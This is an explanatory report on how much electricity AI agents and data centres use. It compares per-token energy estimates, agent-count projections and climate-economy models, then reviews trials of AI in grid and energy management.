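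A token is also a poor unit of energy because agents take most of their input from cache, which saves arithmetic. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, over 95% of the input came from cache. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. At about two operations per active parameter, a million new tokens take roughly 10¹⁷ operations, or 19 Wh at an H100's best efficiency. If 95% of the tokens are cached, the arithmetic takes only 1 Wh. The rest of the 50 Wh must go to fetching data, running larger models and powering chips that sit partly idle.

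### Why the two results differ thirtyfold

The forum model implies about 1,700 Wh per million tokens, roughly thirty times the figure from Hausfather's log, and both can't be right for the same service. If the log is right, electricity for a million tokens costs a third of a cent. Since electricity is 12% of running costs, the whole service would cost about 3 cents for tokens that sell for a dollar or more. But the forum author cites company accounts in which OpenAI and Anthropic spend around 60% of their revenue on delivering their services. The difference may be partly because subscribers pay much less than the list price per token, and because the companies' costs include free users and spare capacity. The log-based estimate may also be too low.

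Another reason to suspect that 150 TWh is too low is that AI-focused data centres already used about that much in 2025 without doing the work of a billion people. Much of that electricity went to training, chat, video and research, but the comparison still suggests that useful work takes more tokens, or more energy per token, than the example assumes.

Rohit Krishnan used a third method, based on chip counts, in a January 2025 post on the blog Strange Loop Canon. Krishnan assumed that an AGI would run on a single H100 drawing 500 W, and expected data centres to use 12% of American electricity by 2030, with AI using 40% of that, or 192 TWh. That would power 44 million chips, each using 4.38 MWh a year. Krishnan roughly doubled the number to cover the whole world, then halved it to allow for practical limits such as heat, and arrived at about 40 million agents working day and night.

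The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Krishnan chose one chip per AGI for simplicity, and judged costs by a version of OpenAI's o3 model that cost $2,000 to $3,000 per task. The 500 W figure also leaves out the rest of the server, which would roughly triple it. But Krishnan identified chip supply as a constraint, since the scenario needed around 33 million chips at the outset, when Nvidia was making about 2 million a year.

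Li and Bye (2026) made a more detailed estimate of the number of AI agents for Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many chips that memory would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

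Li and Bye give no energy figure, but the limit on memory supply provides a rough one. It allows at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year, or 75 GW over three years.

| Basis of the estimate | Power per agent or worker-equivalent while working |
|---|---|
| Forum model, from prices | 2,500 W |
| Li and Bye, most capable models, at 75 GW | 440–2,300 W |
| Krishnan, one H100 chip | 500 W |
| Worked example, from a usage log | 75 W |
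| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 75 GW | 40 W |

Milkweed's *Compute as People* reached a similar figure from benchmark results, about half an hour on an H100 for each hour of expert labour. At 1.5 kW per chip, that averages 750 W over the hour. The estimate applies only to tasks that models could already solve.

The estimates differ partly because they assume agents work at different paces. Li and Bye count agents that run without a break, whereas the worked example spreads a day's tokens over eight hours. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, uses 20 tokens a second as the slowest speed in its tests of how many agents a system can run with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that speed an agent writes 72,000 tokens an hour. If it reads as many tokens for each one it writes as GitHub's Copilot does, it processes about 20 million an hour, which is two days' work in the worked example. At 60 Wh per million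 tokens, including overhead, it would draw 1,200 W, well within the range for the most capable models. The log and the chip count may therefore be consistent if agents work much faster than people. The forum model is still an outlier because it gives 2,500 W for an agent working at a human pace.

The firm's test measures agents per megawatt. Such measurements could replace the guesses about energy per token, though someone would still have to find out how much useful work an agent does in an hour.

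### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on roughly 20 W. Over an eight-hour workday it uses 160 Wh, about a quarter of the 600 Wh in the worked example and less than a hundredth of the forum model's 20 kWh. The brains of all 3.6 billion workers draw 72 GW around the clock, or about 630 TWh a year, somewhat more than data centres used in 2025.

The human brain achieves general intelligence on 20 W, so the hundreds of watts that a leading AI agent seems to need are not a physical minimum. This does not show that engineers can reach 20 W with silicon chips, or how long that might take. The brain stores and processes information in the same tissue, while a conventional chip uses much of its energy moving data to and from memory. Better chips might match the brain's efficiency, or progress might stall well short of it.

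AI could do a person's work on less than the 20 W a brain uses. A short chat answer takes about 0.34 Wh, as much as a brain uses in a minute, and few people could write the same answer in that time. Copies of a model also share the energy used to train it, whereas every new worker has to grow up and learn separately, and a brain uses about 3.5 MWh in its first twenty years. If a training run takes 100 GWh and the finished model then does the work of a billion people, the run adds 100 Wh per worker-equivalent.

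Comparing operations instead of watts isn't necessarily more rigorous, because nobody knows how many operations the brain performs. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy treated anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second as plausible. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ per second while drawing 700 W. If the brain also performs 10¹⁵, using about 20 W, it is 35 times as efficient as the chip. Across Carlsmith's range, it could be anywhere from about a third as efficient to 3,500 times as efficient.

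Estimates of how many digital workers AI could supply depend heavily on how much computation each worker is assumed to need. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had enough compute for tens of millions, though only on a narrow set of tasks. If each worker instead needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure assumed for the human brain, the same compute would support only about 100,000, roughly 500 times fewer, by Epoch AI's calculation. Today's models evidently do some jobs with much less computation than that, but it is unknown whether they could do every job with so little.

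### Why a fixed energy per task misleads

All these calculations use the AI of a particular moment, so they become outdated quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost fell 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. An o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

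The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest when the score is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Some of the early decline would then come from shrinking profit margins rather than lower electricity use. The rate also varies by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites declines of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. The energy needed for a given task has probably fallen quickly too, since the IEA estimates a decline of at least tenfold a year. But benchmark questions have known answers, and a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finished work would fall more slowly because it includes retries, checking and a person's approval.

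Even the slower rates greatly reduce the result. If energy per task fell 13-fold a year, the 150 TWh in the worked example would become 12 TWh after one year and less than 1 TWh after two. If it fell 4.7-fold a year, the total would be below 7 TWh after two years. The forum author's calculation for 2030 keeps hardware efficiency constant for four years, so it is more useful as an estimate of what today's AI would need than as a forecast.

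The 13-fold decline applies to people who keep giving AI the same tasks at the same standard, so it doesn't show that AI will soon use hardly any electricity. Many users instead switch to the newest model and give it harder tasks. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of running leading models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. If energy use rose in proportion to price, a user who always switched to the newest model would use more electricity each year, even as last year's tasks came to need very little.

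So far, users have wanted more AI than efficiency gains could provide. The capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their compute grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Demand for tokens nevertheless appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

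That could change if cheap models become good enough for most jobs. A company that needs its invoices processed gains little from a model that can also prove theorems, so its electricity use could fall by most of the 13-fold annual saving. Companies in research, trading or cyberdefence have reason to use each saving for more or better reasoning, because their results depend on outdoing rivals. The electricity AI would need to do "half the world's work" therefore depends heavily on which work it does and how far people want it to outperform humans.

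## Energy-economy models that run to 2050 and 2100

How much AI people use will also depend on how rich they are and on competing demand for electricity. Energy-economy models, which researchers built mainly to study climate policy, are meant to account for both. They run to 2050 or 2100 because power plants last for decades and carbon dioxide (CO₂) stays in the air much longer. Several groups have now added AI or data centres to such models.

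A typical model divides the economy into sectors such as steel, transport and heating. Rising population and income increase the demand for each sector's output, and each sector buys fuel or electricity to produce it. If buyers want more electricity than power companies would supply at the current price, the price rises. Some buyers then use less, and power companies build more plants, mostly of the cheapest kinds. The model repeats the calculation until supply equals demand in every market, works out emissions from the fuel burned, and then moves on a few years. Data centres therefore compete with electric cars and heat pumps for power, an effect that is missing from estimates based only on chip shipments.

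Two numbers set how strongly demand responds. Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1%. Price elasticity is the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by 1%, and it is normally negative. If *a* is the income elasticity and *b* the price elasticity, then in the simplest form:

growth in demand = (growth in income)^a × (growth in price)^b

where each term is a ratio to the starting year. With elasticities of 2.5 and −0.7, 10% more income raises demand by 27%, and a 10% higher price lowers it by 6%.

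### An AI sector for the United States

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI computing sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a widely used model of energy, land use and climate, and ran it for the United States. They start from the same product of compute and energy intensity as other projections:

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

Here S is compute, which GCAM derives from income and prices, and γ is the energy intensity of compute. In the baseline, γ stays constant and AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

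These totals are plausible for data centres as a whole. In the IEA's Base Case, all American data centres use 426 TWh in 2030, so the model's "AI" sector probably represents the entire industry. In the EIA's projections for 2050, servers alone use 446 to 818 TWh, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026).

The amount of compute behind the totals is less believable. Kim and colleagues set γ at 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ EJ per 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per FLOP. (A footnote in the paper treats EJ per 10²⁴ FLOP and joules per FLOP as equal, though they differ by a factor of a million, but this error does not affect the results.) An H100 running at peak efficiency uses about a hundredth as much energy per operation, and even a poorly used one in an inefficient building uses perhaps a twentieth. Kim and colleagues doubled a published coefficient so that total electricity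 would match observed statistics. That makes the starting level of electricity about right, but S is better read as an index of activity than as a count of operations on AI chips.

Because γ is fixed, compute in the baseline grows only as fast as electricity. It doubles between 2030 and 2050, growth of 3.5% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the world's AI chips recently grew 2.6-fold in one year.

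### How much price and income matter

When Kim and colleagues then set the price elasticity to −0.2 or −1.2 instead of −0.7, electricity demand changed by no more than 5%. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased demand in 2050 by about 150%.

Price has little effect on demand in the model because the model's price of computing barely changes, so the result does not show that AI's users ignore prices. Changing the elasticity by 0.5 moves demand by at most 5%, which implies a price change of at most about 10%. In reality, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At an elasticity of −0.7, a 13-fold price cut would raise use sixfold, and at −1.2 it would raise use 22-fold.

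Kim and colleagues also conclude that price-based policies have limited effect on AI's electricity use, which is more convincing for a tax on electricity or carbon. Electricity makes up about 11% of the cost of running an H100. Doubling its price would raise the cost of computing by 11%, and use would fall by 7% at an elasticity of −0.7. Other electricity users don't respond much either. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026) puts the elasticity at −0.16 within a year and −0.38 in the long run, based mostly on household data. The long-run response is about half as large in industry and commerce.

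The income elasticity matters much more, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Kim and colleagues draw a range of 1.6 to 2.0 from studies of comparable services and describe values up to 2.5 as a more aggressive case, but they use 2.5 as their baseline.

The paper's subtitle refers to "post-AGI scaling", but nothing in its description of the model allows for AI to speed up economic growth. The results suggest two conflicting growth rates, both ordinary and achievable without AGI. At an elasticity of 2.5 and with steady prices, demand doubles if income rises by 32%, which over twenty years is 1.4% a year. The 150% increase at the higher elasticity implies faster growth, with income reaching 2.5 times its starting level. If the starting year is around 2020, that is about 3% a year, close to the American average since the Second World War.

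If AI raised American income growth to 4% a year from 2030, demand at the baseline elasticity would rise sevenfold by 2050, to about 3,000 TWh instead of 830. The study's 830 TWh projection therefore assumes a normally growing economy and is of little use for estimating demand in one that AI has transformed.

### When does demand outgrow efficiency?

In two further cases, γ falls over time. In the Rapid case, computing per joule doubles every 2.34 years (34% a year) until 2035. In the Slow case, it improves by "roughly 180% per decade", which could mean it reaches 1.8 times its starting level after ten years (6% a year) or 2.8 times (11% a year).

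When prices are steady, electricity use grows if income growth times income elasticity exceeds the yearly efficiency gain. If income grows by 2% a year, the elasticity must be above about 3 for electricity use to grow when efficiency improves by 6% a year, above about 5 when it improves by 11%, and above about 15 when it improves by 34%. This helps to explain why Kim and colleagues find that electricity use rises at moderate elasticities in the Slow case but only at very high ones in the Rapid case, at least until 2035. After that, efficiency stops improving in the Rapid case, and any further income growth raises electricity use.

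Kim and colleagues consider the Rapid results implausibly low and treat the case as a stress test. The implausible part seems to be the slow growth of demand. Epoch AI finds that chips have been improving by 40% a year, faster than in the Rapid case, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. A model in which AI use depends only on income and a nearly constant price cannot represent people finding new uses for a technology that keeps getting better.

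### Rebound, direct and indirect

Direct rebound is the extra use of AI that follows when greater efficiency makes it cheaper. Suppose a service completes 1,000 tasks a day at 10 Wh each, using 10 kWh a day. A new chip then halves both the price and the energy per task.

| Price elasticity | Tasks a day | Electricity a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 kWh |
| −0.5 | 1,414 | 7.1 kWh |
| −1 | 2,000 | 10 kWh |
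| −1.5 | 2,828 | 14.1 kWh |

Efficiency gains stop saving energy at an elasticity of −1. If demand is more elastic than that, a more efficient chip increases total energy use, an outcome known as Jevons' paradox. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) trace the paradox to the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal as it used coal more efficiently. They argue that the same could easily happen with AI.

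The elasticity threshold of −1 applies only if the whole price of computing falls in proportion to its energy use. If a chip uses half the electricity but has the same purchase price and does the same work, an hour of computing falls from $1.12 to $1.06. Demand would have to be extremely sensitive to price, with an elasticity of about −13, to cancel the energy saving. Better cooling or lower-power chips should therefore save energy, while software that gets more work from each chip may not, because it also spreads the chip's purchase price over more work.

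Recent experience looks close to the threshold. The IEA's figures imply that energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while the number of tasks grew about fifteenfold. If prices fell as much as energy per task, the elasticity would be −1.2. But AI also became more capable and gained many new users, so the response to price alone was probably weaker.

Indirect rebound is the extra energy people use elsewhere because AI has made them richer. It can quickly become large because the rest of the economy is much bigger than AI. If electricity use rises in proportion to income, a 1.7% increase in the size of the world economy from AI would raise electricity use by as much as all data centres used in 2025.

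He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, estimate how energy use changes when American firms adopt AI in their own operations. If AI cuts energy per unit of output by a fraction η, output has to grow by η/(1−η) to cancel the saving, which is 11% for a 10% cut and 100% for a 50% cut. They find that full adoption would save 64 TWh a year in commercial buildings but add 366 TWh in industry and 328 TWh in transport, counting all fuels. The net increase, about 630 TWh a year, is more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

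The signs of these results depend mostly on assumptions about demand. At the midpoints of the ranges He and colleagues chose, AI makes industry 17% more efficient and industrial activity grows by 58%. Growth of 20% would be enough to cancel the energy saving. Activity in commercial buildings grows by only 12%. He and colleagues had to rely on studies of other technologies because nobody has yet measured rebound from AI in these sectors. A 58% expansion seems large for a 17% saving, although cheaper labour as well as cheaper energy could contribute to it.

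### En-ROADS: AI's own warming and the warming from growth

*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) covers both kinds of rebound worldwide. Its framework is now part of En-ROADS, a climate simulator from MIT and the non-profit Climate Interactive in which users move sliders to see the effect on temperature by 2100. The framework calculates data-centre emissions as the product of population, income per person, compute per dollar of income, energy per unit of compute, and carbon per unit of electricity.

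Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* describes five feedback loops that change these factors. Three increase use:

- Experience with AI leads to better systems and new uses.
- Falling costs encourage more use, which is direct rebound.
- AI makes the whole economy more productive. The default strength of this loop is zero.

The other two loops lower the costs that hold growth back. As companies build more data centres, they learn to build them more cheaply and run them on less energy. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs* give the example of a 20% cut in the energy intensity of new equipment each time capacity doubles. If all the equipment were new, doubling capacity would raise electricity use by 60% (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). This learning slows the growth of energy use, but energy use would fall only if each doubling cut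 energy intensity by more than half.

In the baseline, data centres use about 810 TWh in 2026 and nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100, just over 3% of all energy use. The 2026 figure is well above Gartner's 565 TWh for the same year. Annual emissions rise from 0.4 to 1.25 billion tonnes of CO₂.

According to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), AI and data centres directly add perhaps 0.1°C to warming by 2100. A rough calculation gives a lower figure of about 0.03°C. It assumes that emissions average 0.8 billion tonnes a year, which adds up to about 60 billion tonnes by 2100, and uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimate that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by around 0.45°C. Both estimates of the direct effect are small next to the 3.3°C of total warming in the baseline.

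This also explains why a fourfold cut in AI's energy intensity makes almost no difference to the climate. The cut would avoid at most three-quarters of 0.1°C of warming if AI use stayed the same, and direct rebound, the extra AI use it encourages, cancels part of that.

Economic growth has a larger effect. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% bigger, En-ROADS projects 3.6°C of warming in 2100 instead of 3.3°C, assuming no new climate policy. Spread evenly to 2100, a 25% gain is only 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. The model's user chooses the size of the boost, so the result isn't evidence that AI will cause that growth.

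### When the model itself produces the growth

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) extended DICE, a well-known model of the economy and climate, so that investment in AI raises growth by speeding up innovation and automating more work. They fitted one version to the modest effects of earlier information technology and another to past industrial revolutions. Both versions assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne.

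| In 2100 | AI like earlier IT | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Extra CO₂ from AI computing, billion tonnes a year | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Extra CO₂ from a larger economy | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| CO₂ that AI helps to avoid | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Extra warming | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

Ye and colleagues agree with Sterman and Turliuk that faster growth makes AI's climate effect much worse, but they disagree about where the emissions come from. In the industrial-revolution case, computing adds nearly twice as much CO₂ as the rest of the larger economy. Even in the modest case, it adds about eight times as much as data centres emit in En-ROADS.

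The reason is probably that this version of DICE has no energy sector. It assigns a quantity of CO₂ to each dollar of AI equipment, including the emissions from making it, and lowers that quantity along a fixed path. Emissions therefore rise steeply when AI investment does, and AI companies in the model cannot choose to switch to solar or nuclear power. En-ROADS has a power sector that gets cleaner over time, so its lower figure for data centres seems more credible, though En-ROADS also assumes slower growth in AI.

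Climate policy changes the result more than any assumption about AI's efficiency does. In the industrial-revolution case, climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's economic gains under weak policy, but only about 1% under the carbon price that Ye and colleagues calculate to be best. That price also makes investment in AI more attractive, because the investment earns more in an economy less damaged by climate change.

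### Carbon debt

AI might still reduce emissions overall, for instance by helping to invent cheaper clean energy. Sterman and Turliuk object that AI's emissions come now and the savings later, leaving a "carbon debt". An invention has to get from the laboratory to pilot plants, and then needs investors, factories and local consent, before it cuts emissions on a large scale.

Even a large improvement in one energy technology may do little for the climate by itself. Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes a test in which Sterman halved the cost of new nuclear plants in En-ROADS. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced some coal and gas, but it also replaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built, so the climate benefit was negligible.

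Sterman and Turliuk write that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality", because extra warming and damage persist after AI becomes carbon neutral. This is clearly true of damage, since melted ice and burned forests do not return when emissions fall. For temperature, it depends on how carbon neutrality is defined. If annual emissions only fall back to the level they would have had without AI, the extra CO₂ stays in the air and the warming persists. If AI later avoids as many tonnes as it caused, total emissions end up the same as they would have been without AI, and the long-run temperature is roughly the same too.

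A separate study estimates that a rapid rollout of AI could add almost 3 billion tonnes of CO₂ before savings outweigh emissions, as reported in Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is about four weeks of the world's current emissions. It would be easy to offset if AI cut other sectors' emissions even slightly, but hard to offset if AI also made the economy grow faster without cleaner energy. Climate Interactive expects the benefits to outweigh the added emissions in the long term.

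AI could also help companies find and extract more oil and gas, an effect that En-ROADS leaves out. Elizabeth Greenberg, a technology journalist, reports on modelling by Will Alpine and colleagues in which, without policy intervention, this use of AI makes the world economy more carbon-intensive.

### Limits from chips and the grid

None of these models asks whether companies can build data centres fast enough. Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine*, do. They work at DNV, a Norwegian firm that advises the energy industry, and their model runs to 2060 with nine feedback loops. Companies want to build data centres when demand for computing exceeds capacity, but they can complete only part of what they want:

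share built = the smaller of (available grid power ÷ power needed) and (available chips ÷ chips needed)

Scarcity also leads to expansion. Rising demand brings investment in the grid after a delay, and larger chip orders lower prices and fund better chips. In the North American results, data centres' energy use more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, growing about 4% a year.

In the base run, the grid can add up to 15 GW a year, which does not limit AI or ordinary computing. Cutting available grid power to a half or a quarter reduces AI's energy use from the 2030s but leaves ordinary computing unaffected. When chips' energy efficiency is doubled or halved, AI's energy use changes roughly in inverse proportion, so efficiency gains cause only a weak rebound in use in this model.

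The third test changes how much computing each chip can do. Doubling that amount barely raises energy use, but halving it lowers energy use drastically because slower chips make computing more expensive and customers buy much less of it. Poor progress in chips could therefore limit AI's electricity use more than good progress would.

Parts of this model already look dated. In it, AI overtakes general computing only in the 2030s, whereas the IEA expects AI-focused sites to use half of data-centre electricity by 2030. Climate Interactive calibrated En-ROADS partly to DNV's projections, so any agreement between the two does not independently confirm either.

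### Europe in 21 scenarios

Data centres also need power at every hour of the day, a constraint that yearly totals don't show. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026) models the power systems of 33 European countries hour by hour on representative days. The model finds the combination of new power plants, batteries, cross-border lines and data centre locations with the lowest total cost. The paper takes growth projections from the IEA, the consultancy McKinsey and the market analysts ICIS, and extends each in seven ways, from rapid growth to collapse.

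Across the 21 scenarios, AI adds between 73 and 723 TWh of demand in 2050, and about 280 TWh in a middle case. Wind and solar supply much of this over the year, but on still winter days the system needs plants that can run on demand. For many years these are mostly gas plants, and in 17 of the scenarios emissions are higher than they would be without AI until about 2045. In the middle case, the average cost of electricity rises from €125 to €160 per megawatt-hour in the UK and from €106 to €120 in Germany.

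Annual electricity surpluses are a poor guide to where data centres should go. The Nordic countries have plenty of hydropower and wind but struggle to meet demand in cold, calm weather, and most of their growth in data centres stops after 2030. Spain and Portugal, with mild winters and cheap solar power, gain 16 GW of data centres by 2050, though they also need gas plants for backup.

The extra emissions between 2030 and 2050 total 67 to 181 million tonnes, which is small compared with the European Union's greenhouse gas emissions of about 3 billion tonnes a year. But Hemmati and colleagues start from an official scenario designed to reach net zero by 2050, with rapid growth in renewables. Their finding that Europe can still meet that target therefore partly follows from the scenario they chose, and a slower transition would make AI's share of emissions larger.

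In three scenarios, AI falls short of expectations and data-centre capacity shrinks at some point between 2035 and 2045, after power companies have built plants to serve it. Investment in the model is based on only the next five years, so it does not account for this drop in advance. By 2050, the system has about 40 GW more gas capacity and fewer renewables than if AI had kept growing. Electricity also costs €2 to €4 more per megawatt-hour despite lower total demand, which suggests that overbuilding could be expensive.

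### Why the models disagree

The models cover different regions and years, and they treat economic growth differently. Some include all data centres, while others are meant to include only AI.

| Model | Where growth in AI use comes from | Can AI speed up the economy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCAM (Kim and colleagues) | Income and prices | No | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 (US) |
| En-ROADS | Income, costs and experience | Only if the user chooses | 810 TWh in 2026, 6,500 TWh in 2100 (world) |
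| DICE with AI (Ye and colleagues) | Investment for profit | Yes | 0.1 or 0.8°C of extra warming |
| DNV (Özgün and colleagues) | Demand for computing, chips and grid | No | More than fourfold from 2025 to 2060 (North America) |
| European model (Hemmati and colleagues) | Set in advance | No | 73–723 TWh extra in 2050 |

Electricity use grows by an average of about 3% to 4% a year over the full period in the first, second and fourth of these models, compared with 16% a year in the IEA's latest path to 2030. Growth will probably slow at some point, but in most of the models the slowdown comes from assumptions about elasticities, saturation or the expected size of the market. Those assumptions could fail if AI came to do most cognitive work, and past experience with information technology would then be a poor guide to the correct values.

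Koomey and Eric Masanet conclude that large-scale economic models represent technological change too coarsely to test such interactions (Koomey 2026, *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*). New kinds of model may be needed.

The most important omission for an economy with AGI is that none of these models include AI building power plants. In GCAM, the AI sector buys electricity and sells computing. En-ROADS users can manually lower the cost of nuclear or solar power, but a more productive economy does not automatically shorten construction times. DNV's model caps how fast the grid can grow, and the European model uses building rates from official plans. Only Ye and colleagues allow AI to automate physical production, but their model does not include power plants.

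In these models, a large economic boost from AI therefore raises demand, while supply still grows only as fast as human crews and existing factories allow. If robots could install solar panels, lay cables and make the equipment for both, supply might grow as fast as demand or faster, and electricity could become cheaper even as the economy used far more of it. To represent this, a model would have to treat labour, machines and materials as separate inputs to building a power plant and let AI replace the labour.

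## Trials and deployments of AI in the energy system

Energy companies already use AI for relatively small tasks, such as forecasting wind or controlling a building's heating. The energy savings that companies report are mostly between 2% and 10%, and few come from trials with a comparison group.

Each example below has a stated baseline. Spencer and Singh report the Chilean and battery results, and the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) reports those from Sweden and Pennsylvania.

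| Use | Baseline | Result | Measured or reported by | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging electric cars, UK | Similar customers without the tariff | 42% less household demand at the evening peak | Centre for Net Zero | Randomised trial |
| Weather forecasts for wind power, Chile | Previous industry standard | Up to 15% more accurate | IEA case study | Routine use |
| Heating and ventilation in 600 schools, Sweden | Conventional automatic controls | About 10% less electricity | Study cited by the IEA | Routine use |
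| Flexible limits on a power line, Pennsylvania | Fixed limit | $65 million saved in a year | PPL, the utility | Routine use |
| Grid-connection studies, central United States | Operator's existing software | Early phase takes days, not months | MISO, the grid operator | Routine use |
| Screening battery materials, United States | Standard quantum-mechanical calculation | 1,500 times faster | IEA case study | Computer prediction |

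### Two trials of car charging

The Centre for Net Zero, a research institute founded by the British supplier Octopus Energy, tested a tariff under which AI decides when to charge each customer's car. The study covered 13,000 drivers, according to BusinessGreen's *AI-managed EV charging could cut bills by £650 a year*. The researchers offered randomly chosen customers money to join, which let them separate the tariff's effect from the habits of people who would have signed up anyway. Evison (2025) reports in *AI-managed EV charging 'could save £650' on bills* that all car charging moved to off-peak hours.

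The £650 saving in these headlines is for a driver who switches from a standard flat tariff. The average saving in the trial was about £340 a year, and households' total electricity use did not change, as EV Fleet World notes. The tariff moved demand to hours when power was cheaper and the grid less strained.

In a California trial of managed charging for electric cars, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) found almost no effect. Earlier trials had recruited volunteers, but this one included all the electric cars within a utility. Its registered design, *Electric vehicle managed charging experiment* (2024), randomly assigned households to data collection, steep time-of-use prices or managed charging. Few households enrolled, even when the incentives were high. Across everyone who received the offer, including those who didn't accept, Burlig and colleagues could rule out even a modest effect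 on electricity consumption.

The two results are compatible, because the average effect on a population is the effect on participants multiplied by the share who take part. If 5% of households joined and each cut its peak demand by 42%, average peak demand would fall by about 2%. Households also have to use the equipment they have. More than half of Britain's car chargers can schedule charging, but the IEA finds that most households with an electric car still charge it as soon as they get home, when demand is highest.

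A simpler alternative is to make electricity cheaper at night and let drivers set their own timers. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* that this moves charging out of peak hours but creates new, larger "shadow peaks" because many cars start charging at once. Managing the charging centrally avoided these peaks. Some coordination is therefore valuable, though a fairly simple program that staggers start times might provide much of the benefit.

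### Would ordinary software do as well?

Power lines heat up as they carry more current, so operators traditionally set a fixed limit that is safe in hot, still weather. Dynamic line rating raises the limit when wind or cold air cools the line. The IEA reports that lines can typically carry 20–30% more than their fixed rating about 90% of the time. Its summary page, *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, says that AI could free up to 175 GW of transmission capacity in existing lines. The full report attributes 115 to 175 GW to dynamic line rating, which it says does not necessarily rely on AI. AI helps operators decide how best to use the extra capacity, so only some of the 175 GW can be attributed to AI.

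Connection studies raise a similar problem. Before a new power plant connects, the grid operator must work out which lines it would overload and what the upgrades would cost. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, automated this with a program called SUGAR. *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal) reports that SUGAR found more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software identified. ESIG (2025), an association of grid specialists, lists the steps that SUGAR automates, such as building a model of the grid, solving for the power flows and estimating costs. None of these steps needs a system that learns from data.

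The faster program also did not clear the queue. RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)* reports that MISO's 2022 and 2023 study cycles fell behind schedule again while MISO was producing results with the new process. A connection often takes five to ten years, so saving a few months of calculation makes only a small difference unless the other steps speed up too.

The Swedish schools are better evidence of AI's own effect, because they already had automatic controls. The new system takes data from nearly 10,000 sensors, builds a digital model of each school and recalculates the best settings every 15 minutes. However, the IEA does not mention any schools that kept the old controls for comparison, so milder weather or changes in how people used the buildings could explain part of the saving. Rémi Paccou, who co-wrote the study the IEA cites, works for Schneider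 Electric, which sells building controls.

### Faster research, slow adoption

AI's main advantage in the search for new materials is speed. The American laboratory used AI to predict the properties of possible battery materials, and finished in days a search that would normally have taken years of computing and experiments. One candidate might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%, according to Spencer and Singh. The search for solar cell materials is similarly large, since researchers have made less than 0.01% of the possible perovskites, a family of crystals that could make solar panels cheaper.

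A promising candidate is still far from being a product. According to the IEA, past energy technologies, including solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, took over 30 years on average to get from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach a mass market. Even if AI cut ten years of research from a 30-year path to market, 20 years would remain. So these discoveries are unlikely to save much energy by 2035, though they could matter a great deal by 2050.

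### From case studies to a world total

The IEA's Widespread Adoption Case is the most detailed attempt to turn such results into a world total. It estimates what would happen by 2035 if companies used today's AI applications throughout each sector:

saving = the sector's energy use × share of it where AI is adopted × saving per site

The IEA makes these assumptions:

- Companies use only applications that already exist and have real-world case studies behind them.
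- Governments and companies overcome many of the present barriers, such as poor access to data.
- Some limits remain, for instance where a region lacks digital infrastructure.
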